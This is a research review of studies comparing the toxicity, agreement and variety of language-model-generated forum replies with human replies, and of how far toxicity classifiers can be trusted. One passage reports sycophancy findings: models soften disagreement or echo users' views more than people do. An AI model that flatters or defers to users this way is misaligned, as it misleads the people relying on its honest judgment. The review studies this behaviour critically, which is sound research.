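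Nudo and colleagues call this pattern generative exaggeration, meaning that a model overdoes the most noticeable traits of the person it imitates, including toxicity. When DeepSeek's larger model imitated Republican-leaning users, 45% of its zero-shot replies and 95% of its few-shot replies expressed Republican views. For users whose tweets were neutral on average, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. In one published example, a person tells another user to think before voting for Biden. Gemma's imitation of that person opens with "Exactly!", as if agreeing with the tweet, then calls "Sleepy Joe" a menace.

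### What the percentile measure shows

Nudo and colleagues also compared each few-shot reply with the 30 tweets in its prompt. If the reply has toxicity score $t$ and the tweets have scores $r_1, \dots, r_{30}$, its percentile is the share of the tweets that are no more toxic than the reply:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}(r_j \le t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose that 20 of a user's tweets score below 0.10, seven score between 0.10 and 0.30, and three score above 0.50. An agent's reply that scores 0.35 is more toxic than 27 of the 30, so it is at the 90th percentile. The percentile measures a reply's toxicity only relative to that user's own tweets. If a very polite user's tweets all score below 0.04, a reply that scores 0.05 is at the 100th percentile, even though hardly anyone would find it rude.

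People sometimes write things that are more hostile than usual for them, so a single reply at the 90th percentile isn't evidence of exaggeration. Testing for exaggeration requires the distribution of percentiles across many replies. If an agent's replies came from the same distribution as the user's tweets, each reply would be equally likely to take any of the 31 possible ranks. A plot of the percentiles would then be flat, with an average of 50% and about 3% of replies at the 100th percentile.

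For nearly all the models, the replies were mostly above the 50th percentile of the user's 30 tweets for hostility, and this shift was largest in the bigger models. The plots for Google's models were fairly flat apart from a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, so most of their replies varied about as much as a real person's would, but too many were more hostile than any of the user's tweets. The Mistral plots were closer to a bell shape, which suggests that those models produced too few replies as mild as the user's mildest tweets or as hostile as the most hostile ones.

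A model can exaggerate by this measure and still produce fewer toxic replies than people do. If it raises the toxicity scores of a thousand polite users from 0.03 to 0.08, their percentiles jump but no reply comes near 0.6. This may have happened with the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models, since Nudo and colleagues name only Google's models as exceeding the human rate.

The 30 tweets are a sample of the user's earlier posts, and people may be more hostile when they answer a political opponent than when they post in general. If so, even a perfect imitation would rank above the 50th percentile. Nudo and colleagues plotted the percentiles only for generated replies, but they also had each person's real reply to the same tweet. Ranking those replies among the same 30 tweets would show how much of the shift also appears in human replies.

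### Does training cause the exaggeration?

Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training, not to the design of the prompt. They say a model learns to give extra weight to partisan slogans and labels because those words predict the surrounding text well.

The usual training loss penalises too many hashtags just as it penalises too much hostility. Among replies classed as pro-Democratic, about 4% of the human ones contained a hashtag, compared with about half of the few-shot replies by the larger Mistral model. Training on the human replies would bring the model's share back down. A slogan may well help to predict the words that follow it, but that is a reason to raise the probability of those words once the slogan has appeared, not to produce the slogan more often.

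The prompt is a more likely cause than the paper suggests. With the same weights, the models were rarely toxic in the zero-shot condition, so something that changed between the two conditions must matter. The few-shot prompt presents the tweets as a demonstration of the user's personality and tone, then asks for a reply of at most 100 characters that fits this profile. A model that follows instructions well might try to put the whole personality into one short reply. People don't do this when they write their own replies, because they haven't been given such an instruction.

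Training could still contribute in another way, because instruction tuning and preference training reward answers that clearly do what the user asked, and a caricature makes this especially obvious. To test this, a researcher could give a base model the same 30 tweets with no instructions and have it write the next one. If it exaggerated just as much, the problem would start in pretraining. If only instruction-tuned models exaggerated, later training or the instructions would be responsible.

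Length may also explain a little of the toxicity. The middle half of human replies ran from 49 to 127 characters, while the middle half of Gemini's few-shot replies ran from 35 to 74. Perspective may score an insult higher in a short reply, where there is less harmless text around it.

### A claim that prompted replies are too angry

In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, a user's earlier comments on r/science and had it write that user's next comment. In another version of the task, the model filled in a missing comment from the middle of a thread. They conclude that the model overstated anger and understated joy, which seems at first to support the idea that prompted models exaggerate hostility.

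Jain and colleagues' own statistics imply the opposite. They define the difference as the human score minus the generated score, so a positive value means the real comments scored higher on that emotion. In the task with the missing comment, the test statistic was 42.96 for anger and −29.79 for joy. By that definition, the generated comments were less angry and more joyful than the real ones.

The formality result in the same table suggests that the mistake is in the interpretation. The difference for formality is negative, and Jain and colleagues correctly conclude that Gemini was too formal. They read the signs the other way round for anger and joy. Unless their code reversed the subtraction only for emotions, Gemini's replies contained less anger than the human ones, as one would expect from a prompted chatbot. Either way, anger is different from toxicity, and a strictly moderated science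 forum contains less of both than most political threads.

### Permission to use toxic language

The wording of a prompt can change how toxic a model's output is, even when the prompt doesn't include the user's posts. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built a simulated social network for testing moderation policies. They needed some agents to be toxic, so they chose an "uncensored" version of SOLAR, a model with about 10 billion weights. Each agent had a profile with traits such as age, politics and personality. Before running the simulation, the researchers tried three ways of asking for a post or comment.

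| What the prompt said about toxic language | Share scoring above 0.6 | Divergence from real Reddit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| The user is allowed to use it | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| The user should decide, based on personality and context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the toxicity scores of the generated texts and those of real Reddit comments, so a lower value means a closer match. Every row used the same model and profiles. Removing a model's refusals evidently doesn't make it write like an average Reddit user, since this model's texts stayed polite until the prompt mentioned toxic language.

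The 0.03% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of 50 texts for each version of a prompt, since even one toxic text in 100 would be 1%. Perhaps the sample was larger or the figure should be 3%. Either way, it would be far below 27.43%.

Fidone and colleagues used the last wording because it came closest to Reddit. That is a sensible way to build a simulator, but the close match results from their choice, so it isn't evidence that prompted models are naturally as toxic as people. Results from the same model with another wording would have supported the claim that generated comments are far too mild, or that they are far too hostile.

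Even with the overall distribution matched, the simulation exaggerated some links between personality and toxicity. Less agreeable Reddit users write slightly more toxic comments, with a correlation of −0.18 between agreeableness and toxicity, but among the agents the correlation was −0.32. The correlations for conscientiousness and neuroticism were also stronger in the simulation. Fidone and colleagues present these results as a sign of realism because the correlations have the same direction in both groups. The results also look like what Nudo and colleagues found, that agents act out their profiles more than people do. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the prompt specified each agent's personality exactly, while personality labels for real people contain errors that weaken any correlation.

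The toxicity of an agent's comment also correlated with the toxicity of the post or comment it answered (0.39). When the researchers put the five most toxic agents in a small group with the least toxic one, the agents were generally more toxic than in the full population. A prompt that produces a realistic level of toxicity in one thread may therefore produce too much in another.

### Separating prompting from fine-tuning

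A fair test of prompting against fine-tuning would give the same prompts to a model before and after training on comments. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *RedditPersona*, but they measured sentiment instead of toxicity. They fine-tuned Granite 4.1-3B, a small instruction-tuned model from IBM, on comments from 112 Reddit forums related to city life and well-being. They grouped users into communities in five ways and trained one adapter for each grouping, with the community's name in the prompt. They trained another adapter on all the comments without community labels.

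They scored sentiment with VADER and compared generated with real comments using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $A$ is their average, this is

$$\frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, A) + \frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, A)$$

A score of zero means the distributions are identical. The model without fine-tuning scored 0.302. The adapters with community labels scored between 0.067 and 0.113, and the one without labels scored 0.090. Fine-tuning on Reddit comments therefore removed most of the gap, and specifying the community made little consistent difference.

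This is good evidence that fine-tuning brings the emotional tone of generated comments closer to that of human ones, but weaker evidence about toxicity. "My rent went up again and I feel miserable" is very negative but not toxic, while "Sure, whatever you say, genius" is rude without being obviously negative. A fine-tuned model could therefore write the right number of negative comments but too many or too few insults. Like feature importance, the divergence has no direction, so Ghaffari and colleagues can't use it to show whether the original model was too cheerful or too gloomy.

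The clearest separation comes from *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. The researchers wanted a model whose replies to toxic Reddit comments might calm the conversation. They started with an instruction-tuned Llama 2 13B and varied its training and its prompt. One kind of training used MultiCONAN, a collection of replies to hate speech, and another added ordinary comment–reply pairs from political forums on Reddit. Every version answered the same 128 toxic comments, and the researchers counted a reply as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.5.

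| Fine-tuning data | Extra information in the prompt | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| None | Conversation and user's earlier posts | 0% |
| MultiCONAN | None | 0.8% |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit | None | 13.3% |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit | Conversation and user's earlier posts | 8.6% |

Each row covers 128 replies, so 0.8% is one reply and 13.3% is 17. Fine-tuning on MultiCONAN is a partial control because it changed the weights but barely raised toxicity. Nearly all of the increase came after the researchers added the Reddit comments. However, two versions trained on a different set of replies to hate speech, with the user's earlier posts in the prompt, produced 3.1% and 5.5% toxic replies, so data from ordinary forum conversations are not the only possible source of toxic replies.

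Of the Reddit pairs in the training data, 19.4% were above the same toxicity threshold. The model's rate was lower, at 13.3%, but this may not show attenuation, because the test differed from the training in two ways. Every comment the model answered was toxic, which makes a hostile reply more likely, and the prompt asked it to write as a moderator, which makes one less likely. The comparison would be fairer if the model had answered a normal mix of comments without the moderator instruction.

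Studies disagree partly because some prompt models and others fine-tune them. Instruction-tuned models given a plain prompt are consistently less toxic than people, and fine-tuning on comments brings them closer to the human level. Most of the remaining disagreement is among studies of prompted models, whose toxicity ranges from almost none to well above the human rate.

The effect of including a user's earlier posts in a prompt depends on the instructions that go with them. In the experiments by Nudo and colleagues, adding these posts made replies more toxic. In the counterspeech experiment, the original model stayed at 0% toxic replies when the posts were added, and the rate across all the versions trained on Reddit comments was 7.6% with the posts and 9.9% without them. Nudo and colleagues had told their models to be the user, while the counterspeech researchers had told theirs to answer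 the user. A model can treat the same hostile posts as a style to copy or as behaviour to correct, so a toxicity score for a prompted model means little without the full prompt.

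## Differences that toxicity scores do not show

Two sets of replies can be equally offensive but otherwise have little in common. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had DialoGPT, a small dialogue model trained on 147 million Reddit threads, reply to 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. They compared its replies with those of Reddit users in 500 other such threads.

| Share of replies that | DialoGPT | Reddit users |
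|---|---|---|
| Are offensive | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| Contain profanity | 5.6% | 16.6% |
| Agree with the offensive comment | 13.8% | 21.0% |

DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which got rid of most of the swearing but not the insults. In a separate sample labelled by crowd workers, two-thirds of Reddit users' offensive replies contained profanity, compared with about one in thirty of DialoGPT's. A filter that blocks swear words would therefore stop most of the offensive human replies but almost none of the model's. Reddit users insulted both individuals and demographic groups, while the models that Baheti and colleagues studied mostly made personal attacks.

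The near-perfect match in the first row is partly luck, because the classifier behind it was poor at recognising offensive replies by DialoGPT. Its F1 score on them was 0.49 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). When two people labelled DialoGPT's replies to 250 offensive threads, they found 26.0% offensive, which is still a close match.

### Agreeing with offensive comments

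Perspective scores each reply without its context, so it can miss replies that are hostile only because they agree with a hostile comment, such as "I know, right?" under a racist joke. Crowd workers who could see the whole thread judged that 90.7% of the Reddit replies agreeing with an offensive comment were also offensive.

In the crowd-labelled sample, 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to harmless comments. Replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also more likely to agree with offensive comments, but by a factor of just under two, compared with about three for people. The labels are noisy because the five workers on each thread often disagreed about stance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the combined labels matched those of a careful annotator on 40 threads.

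Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply to it. Suppose 20 out of 100 readers agree with a comment. If 10 of them reply, along with 14 of the other 80, then 42% of the replies agree. A model trained on those replies learns to agree 42% of the time, even though only 20% of readers agreed. This matches the thread, but it becomes a problem if someone has the model answer every offensive comment, including those people would have ignored.

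Making a model more polite doesn't necessarily fix this. Facebook trained its chatbot Blender on Reddit and then on 5,000 polite conversations. The two annotators compared it with DialoGPT and with a version of DialoGPT trained further on replies that were both harmless and neutral in stance.

| Model | Offensive | Agrees with the offensive comment | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
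| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT with further training | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Blender was the least offensive of the three and agreed the most. Its lead over DialoGPT in agreement could be chance with only 250 threads, but the automatic classifier measured a much larger gap on 500 threads, 24.2% against 13.8%. The annotators here must have had a narrower idea of offence than the crowd workers, because at most about half of Blender's agreeing replies can have counted as offensive. The crowd workers might have rated Blender as more offensive.

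The automatic scores are more useful for choosing training comments. Further training on harmless replies cut DialoGPT's offensive replies from 29.6% to 16.0% but raised agreement from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the training replies also had to be neutral in stance, agreement fell to 9.0%, and 18.2% of replies were offensive.

### A newer test with a different human baseline

These models are long out of date. Aldayel and Alokaili (2025), in *EMBRACE*, studied the same question with chatbot logs and reached an apparently opposite result. People mostly disagreed with toxic statements, while chatbots were more inclined to agree, especially when the toxicity was explicit. When the toxicity was only implied, the chatbots were more often neutral. The differences between groups were far too large to be explained by chance.

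However, the humans and the chatbots were doing different things. More than two-thirds of the human exchanges came from a dataset in which experts write replies to counter hate speech, and the rest came from conversations on X about such replies, so these people were unlikely to agree with the hate. The chatbot exchanges came from logs of people using chatbots, where a "toxic statement" may be a request for an offensive joke about a prophet. A chatbot that writes the joke is complying with a request, which isn't quite the same as agreeing with an opinion.

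Ordinary Reddit users agree with offensive comments more than models do, but groups that include many trained opponents of hate speech agree with them less than models do. We can infer little from either result about a current model fine-tuned on comments. A fair test would need people and the model to reply to the same offensive comments, with hostility and agreement labeled separately.

Labelling these differences has become easier. For *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) had coders label 7,388 pairs of human comments in English and Danish. About 15% of the replies were hateful, 37% agreed with the comment above and 38% disagreed. Coders went by what the writer meant, so sarcastic agreement counted as disagreement. Even after training, coders often differed, with an alpha of 0.50 for the agreement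 label on the English tweets. The best classifier trained on these labels had an average F1 score of 0.82 across hate, constructive speech and agreement. That is probably good enough to compare thousands of generated and human replies, but not to judge a single one.

### GPT-4 on the forums of the 2016 election

A model can also be too agreeable towards a whole forum. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) removed the last comment from threads on r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton and prompted GPT-4, without fine-tuning, to write a replacement. The prompt contained either the real author's comments from the previous year, an invented comment supporting the forum's candidate, an invented comment attacking the candidate, or no history.

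When GPT-4 was given no history, its comments were mostly neutral, and under 2% opposed the candidate. When given real histories, it was more supportive and almost never opposed the candidate, even though 22% of the histories on the Trump forum and 11% on the Clinton forum did. It wrote supportive comments more than half the time when given the supportive profile, but hostile ones less than 30% of the time when given the hostile profile. At most about 1% of the comments were violent in any condition.

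The gap between the two invented profiles is the best evidence here. Neutral comments alone are not a sign of failure, because the real comments that GPT-4 was replacing were also mostly neutral about the candidates. The researchers used a temperature of zero, which tends to suppress minority views, but the results with real histories were similar at 0.5 and 1.0. The comment in the anti-Trump profile complains about his time in office, although the threads are from 2016. That mistake might have confused the model, but the anti-Clinton profile has no such error and also fell short.

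The study used GPT-4 to measure support for a candidate, but a comment can support Clinton and still contradict the person it answers. GPT-4 may also have missed sarcastic attacks, in its own comments or in those of real users.

Other recent work suggests that GPT-4 is not the only model that tends to avoid disagreeing, though models do so in different ways. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged the opinions in posts twice, once independently and once in a reply to the user. When a Llama model had disagreed in its independent judgment, its reply softened to partial disagreement 47% of the time. In the same situation, GPT-5 took no side in its reply 18% of the time. Complete reversals were rare. *I understand your perspective* (2026) compared models with people whose comments had changed someone's mind on r/ChangeMyView. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned expressions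 of support far more readily than those people did, but Llama 2 7B and a Mistral model tended to echo the original post less.

Agreement may have risen while toxicity fell on a live forum. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Replies that looked machine-assisted leaned towards the politics of the post they answered, while toxicity fell by about 0.002 from a mean of 0.173.

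The evidence about machine-assisted replies is weak. The researchers identified these replies with a detector from 2019, which gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months of data came before ChatGPT. They treated the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as machine-assisted. People must have written most of those, perhaps people who write longer and more formal comments, so the echoing could be a habit of such writers.

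### What readers found credible and provocative

Provocation is harder to count than swearing or agreement, but researchers can try to measure it with Perspective's INFLAMMATORY attribute or by asking readers. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on comments and replies from polarised Reddit forums, including r/trump, r/conspiracy and r/europe. They compared the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without a prompt that gave the post's title and forum and asked for an engaging, thought-provoking reply.

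Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments without knowing who or what had written each reply. Each comment had five replies, one from each of the four model versions and one from a Reddit user. On a scale from 1 to 5, the fine-tuned model with the prompt scored highest for credibility, at 3.87, ahead of the human replies at 3.71. The original model with the prompt scored highest for provocativeness, at 4.03.

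Pazzaglia and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model outperformed real users in credibility. They report no significance test and no measure of spread, and a gap of 0.16 is very small for ten replies. Suppose that the replies in each set differ in their true credibility with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that ratings of the same reply vary with a standard deviation of 1.1. If everyone rated everything, each set has 160 ratings, and the margin of error for the difference between two sets is about

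$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.5^2}{10} + \frac{1.1^2}{160}\right)} \approx 0.50$$

This margin is three times the reported gap. Pairing replies to the same comment would shrink it somewhat, but most of it comes from having only ten replies. Spreading the same 160 ratings over 100 replies would cut the margin to about 0.28.

The comparison also favors the model because it sets four versions of the model against one set of human replies. If all five sets were equally credible, one of the model's four would come first 80% of the time by chance.

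"Credibility" meant how human a reply seemed, not whether anyone believed it. "Provocativeness" covered both engaging and polarising replies, and the prompt had asked for engaging ones, so the 4.03 rating may partly show that the model followed its instructions. With the same prompt, the model was rated less provocative after fine-tuning on polarised comments than before. Taken at face value, this is evidence against amplification. The paper states that the model's replies grew more extreme in polarised discussions, but it gives no figures for this.

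The experiment would be difficult to repeat because the paper describes the training once as three passes through the data on a single GPU and once as two passes on eight. The ratings show only that a small group of readers did not find the fine-tuned replies obviously artificial. Nobody scored the replies for toxicity, so it is unknown whether the more provocative ones were also more toxic. A study could separate provocation from toxicity by matching generated and human replies on their toxicity scores and then asking readers which ones would make them want to answer angrily.

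### A smaller stock of insults

A thousand comments that all use the same insult can have the same mean toxicity as a thousand that use hundreds of different insults. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) studied this variety in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They used modified Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and a third model, Cogito, to rewrite neutral sentences and negative film reviews in toxic language. They then trained detoxification models, which make toxic text polite, on either these rewrites or human-written toxic sentences.

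The human data contained 390 different insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. The clearer difference is in how often the most common words appeared. One swear word appeared 15,413 times in the text from the larger Qwen3 model, while the most common word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Some of that difference reflects more swearing overall, which the prompt had called for. But the same word also made up 56% of all uses of the Qwen3 model's five most common terms, compared with 42% for the top word in the human data. For the smaller Llama 3 model the figure was 41%, so by this measure it was no more repetitive than people.

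Every detoxification model trained on generated text did worse than the one trained on human text. Pletenev and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% on a score that combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. They attribute it to the narrow vocabulary of the generated text, but their results suggest that the largest drops had another cause.

| Source of the toxic training text | Different insults | Combined score | Loss compared with human text |
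|---|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 0.481 | – |
| Rewritten neutral sentences | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 | 5–11% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 | 25–33% |

The film reviews had a richer vocabulary than the other generated source but gave far worse results. The score for preserved meaning dropped sharply with them, probably because the rewrites had changed what the reviews said. Among the five sets made from neutral sentences, the number of different insults was almost unrelated to the number of insults that the trained model failed to remove. A narrow vocabulary may explain some of the 5–11% loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The paper's "human evaluation" used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It favoured the model trained on human text in 51% to 62% of the decisions that weren't ties.

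These models were rewriting sentences on request. A model fine-tuned on real comments is trained on a forum's whole range of abuse and might reproduce more of it, at least at a temperature near 1. Lower temperatures would favour the most common insults. Counting the different insults in equally large samples of human and generated comments would show whether a particular model's insults are as varied as people's.

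Arguments can become repetitive in the same way. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the main arguments by people were unique, compared with 3.4% of those by the models. The models were also less likely to oppose the motion or take a strong position. Essays are very different from Reddit comments, and these models were not fine-tuned on comments. Still, a forum full of generated replies could have an ordinary toxicity score even if most of the replies made the same few points.

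## How far toxicity scores can be trusted for this comparison

Most comparisons so far rely on scores from automatic classifiers, all of which make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common in human and generated comments mostly cancel out in the comparison, but mistakes that are more common in one group can create a false difference or hide a real one.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose that a share $q$ of a group's comments is truly toxic. A classifier detects a share $t$ of the toxic comments and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate is then

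$$m = qt + (1-q)f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for generated comments ($G$) and human ones ($H$), the measured difference is

$$m_G - m_H = (t - f)(q_G - q_H)$$

As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, these errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 7.5 points. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a similar result for comparisons between different parts of a conversation.

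This protection does not apply when the error rates differ between the groups. In the invented example below, the classifier misses a larger share of the model's toxic comments than of the human ones, perhaps because the model insults people without swearing, as DialoGPT did.

| | Human comments | Generated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 20% | 20% |
| Toxic comments that the classifier detects | 80% | 50% |
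| Harmless comments that it flags | 5% | 5% |
| Measured toxicity rate | 20% | 14% |

The model's comments appear 30% less toxic than people's, although both are equally toxic. Matching scores would also be misleading, because a third of the model's comments would have to be toxic for its measured rate to reach 20%.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because most comments are harmless. If 8% of comments are toxic, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 0.92 points to the measured toxicity rate, while raising the share of toxic comments detected by one point adds only 0.08.

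### Whether classifiers err differently on generated text

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services on datasets with existing labels. Perspective's error rates varied greatly with the kind of text.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Written by people, explicit | 20.9% | 3.3% |
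| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Written by people, implicit | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-generated, implicit | 75.4% | 1.2% |

If 20% of the texts in each of two groups were toxic, the measured rate would be 18.5% in a group with the Civil Comments error rates and 5.9% in a group with the ToxiGen rates. Implicit wording seems to explain much of this gap, because ToxiGen's toxic statements express prejudice without slurs, and Perspective also missed more than half of the implicit hostility that people had written. A model fine-tuned on a forum full of open insults would presumably write more of the toxic text that Perspective catches, so the distortion for a typical comment generator is probably far smaller.

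In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), however, toxicity detection was 20% more accurate on text generated by GPT-3 than on human text. A researcher therefore can't assume that a classifier underestimates or overestimates the toxicity of generated comments.

Repetition makes such errors less predictable. Pletenev and colleagues found that some models use one insult very often. If a classifier misses that word, it misses a large share of the model's abuse. People vary their insults more, so missing one word would affect a smaller share of theirs.

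Comment length can also affect the comparison. According to Hartmann and colleagues in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation omits. A person who argues calmly for two paragraphs and then insults someone may therefore get a low score, while an insult in a model's one-sentence reply would usually fall within the limit.

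### Dialect, reclaimed words and identity terms

Classifiers often give text a higher toxicity score because of the way a group speaks or because the text merely mentions a group. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, the classifier that Pagan and colleagues used. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for text in African-American English as for text in Standard American English, and its identity hate scores were 8.8 times as high.

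Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

This bias cancels if a comment generator uses a dialect as often as the forum's users do, but not if a chatbot answers everyone in standard English. Suppose harmless comments score 0.10 in standard English and 0.18 in African-American English. If 40% of the human comments and 5% of the generated ones are in African-American English, the human comments average 0.132 and the generated ones 0.104. Dialect alone makes the model look about a fifth less toxic than the users.

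Slang causes similar false alarms. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of harmless queer slang, one classifier flagged 7.81% of the examples as toxic and another flagged 31.16%. The highest scores went to examples with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection.

Newer systems don't solve this problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation on 300 posts. Each post contained a slur for Black people, gay people or women, and members of the relevant group had labelled its use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black people. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every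 reclaimed use.

Human labels on such posts are uncertain too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the dataset, found very little agreement among annotators within each group (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21). The annotators also judged each post twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. Neither supposition is true of a generated comment. A fine-tuned model can exactly copy a person's use of a reclaimed slur and get the same score, but readers who know that a program wrote the comment may find it offensive.

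### Scores from different dates

Perspective can give the same text different scores at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues used it to rescore RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after the dataset's creators had first scored it. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

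The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19. If a researcher compared 2020 scores for human text with 2023 scores for a model's output, a model that had copied the human text word for word would appear a third less toxic than its source.

The scores didn't all change by the same amount, so subtracting 0.10 from the old ones wouldn't correct them. Of the sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, about four in five dropped below that level, and scores for threats shifted about twice as much as scores for profanity. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old at the time. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its text hadn't changed.

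These figures show why a new model's score can't be compared directly with a published human average, though they are old and don't show how much Perspective has changed since 2023. A sound comparison requires scoring both sets of comments again, which is possible only if the comments behind the human average are available.

### Language models as toxicity labellers

Perspective is closing, so many researchers will probably have language models label comments instead. To see how this would change what researchers conclude about online conversation, Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. They compared its labels with the majority vote of the crowd workers who had rated each comment. A small Qwen model labelled the same comments, and five other models labelled a 5% sample.

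Claude Haiku flagged far more comments than the crowd did, especially comments that addressed someone as "you". It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The table includes Detoxify, adjusted to flag as many comments as the crowd, as a substitute for Perspective.

| Measure | Crowd workers | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Detoxify |
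|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 7.6% | 22% | 7.6% |
| Harmless comments flagged, no "you" | 5.9% (one worker) | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless comments flagged, four or more uses of "you" | 10.0% (one worker) | 50.9% | 8.4% |
| Change in toxicity per level of reply | −0.12 points | +0.93 points | +0.01 points |
| Toxicity of replies to toxic comments, relative to other replies | 2.39 times | 1.80 times | 2.70 times |

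People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they write "you" more often. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A researcher using Claude Haiku's labels would conclude that discussions get more toxic as they go on, whereas the crowd's labels show a slight decline in toxicity.

Among comments in which no crowd worker had found any toxicity or insult, Claude Haiku still flagged 42.9% of those with four or more uses of "you", compared with 8.3% of those with none. The crowd may have missed some hostility, since "You're lecturing a fence post" is arguably ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post". When Yue and Vance changed "you" to the third person throughout the 5% sample, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. Something besides the pronoun must explain the rest.

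Showing Claude Haiku the parent comment made the problem worse, widening the gap between its trend and the crowd's among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Seeing the parent also strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies in people's ratings but weakened it in models' ratings. Other crowd workers had rated a subset of the replies with the parent visible. In their ratings, replies to toxic comments were 3.36 times as likely to be toxic as other replies, up from 2.48 times in ratings made without the parent. For Claude Haiku, the figure fell from 1.46 to 1.24.

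Yue and Vance tried to reduce the false rise by adding an instruction that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, but this increased it, and extended thinking increased it more. When they instead had Claude Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd had, about a third of the distortion remained. All seven models flagged too many harmless comments containing "you", though some of the open models barely distorted the trend.

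The same bias could make a comment generator seem to amplify the toxicity of human comments. Claude Haiku flagged 12.1% of harmless comments without "you" and about 29% of those with it. If 30% of human comments and 60% of generated ones contained "you", and every comment were harmless, the measured toxicity rates would be about 17% and 22%. A model that had only learned to address people more directly would then seem more hostile than human commenters. Yue and Vance did not test generated forum comments, so the real effect could be smaller. In conversations between people and chatbots, Claude Haiku didn't flag harmless turns more often when they contained "you".

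### What the closure of Perspective changes

Jigsaw's notice of Perspective's closure is undated, but a GitHub user, qixils (2026), posted the accompanying email in *Add Perspective API* on 8 January 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February, and the service runs until 31 December. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no help with migration and recommends no replacement, saying only that Perspective inspired various tools.

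After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old comments or score a new model's comments. This particularly affects the r/news comparison. Someone could still fine-tune the same model on the same data, but couldn't score its comments on the 14 attributes Ahmed and colleagues used. Detoxify covers toxicity, insults and threats, but has no counterpart to INFLAMMATORY or LIKELY_TO_REJECT.

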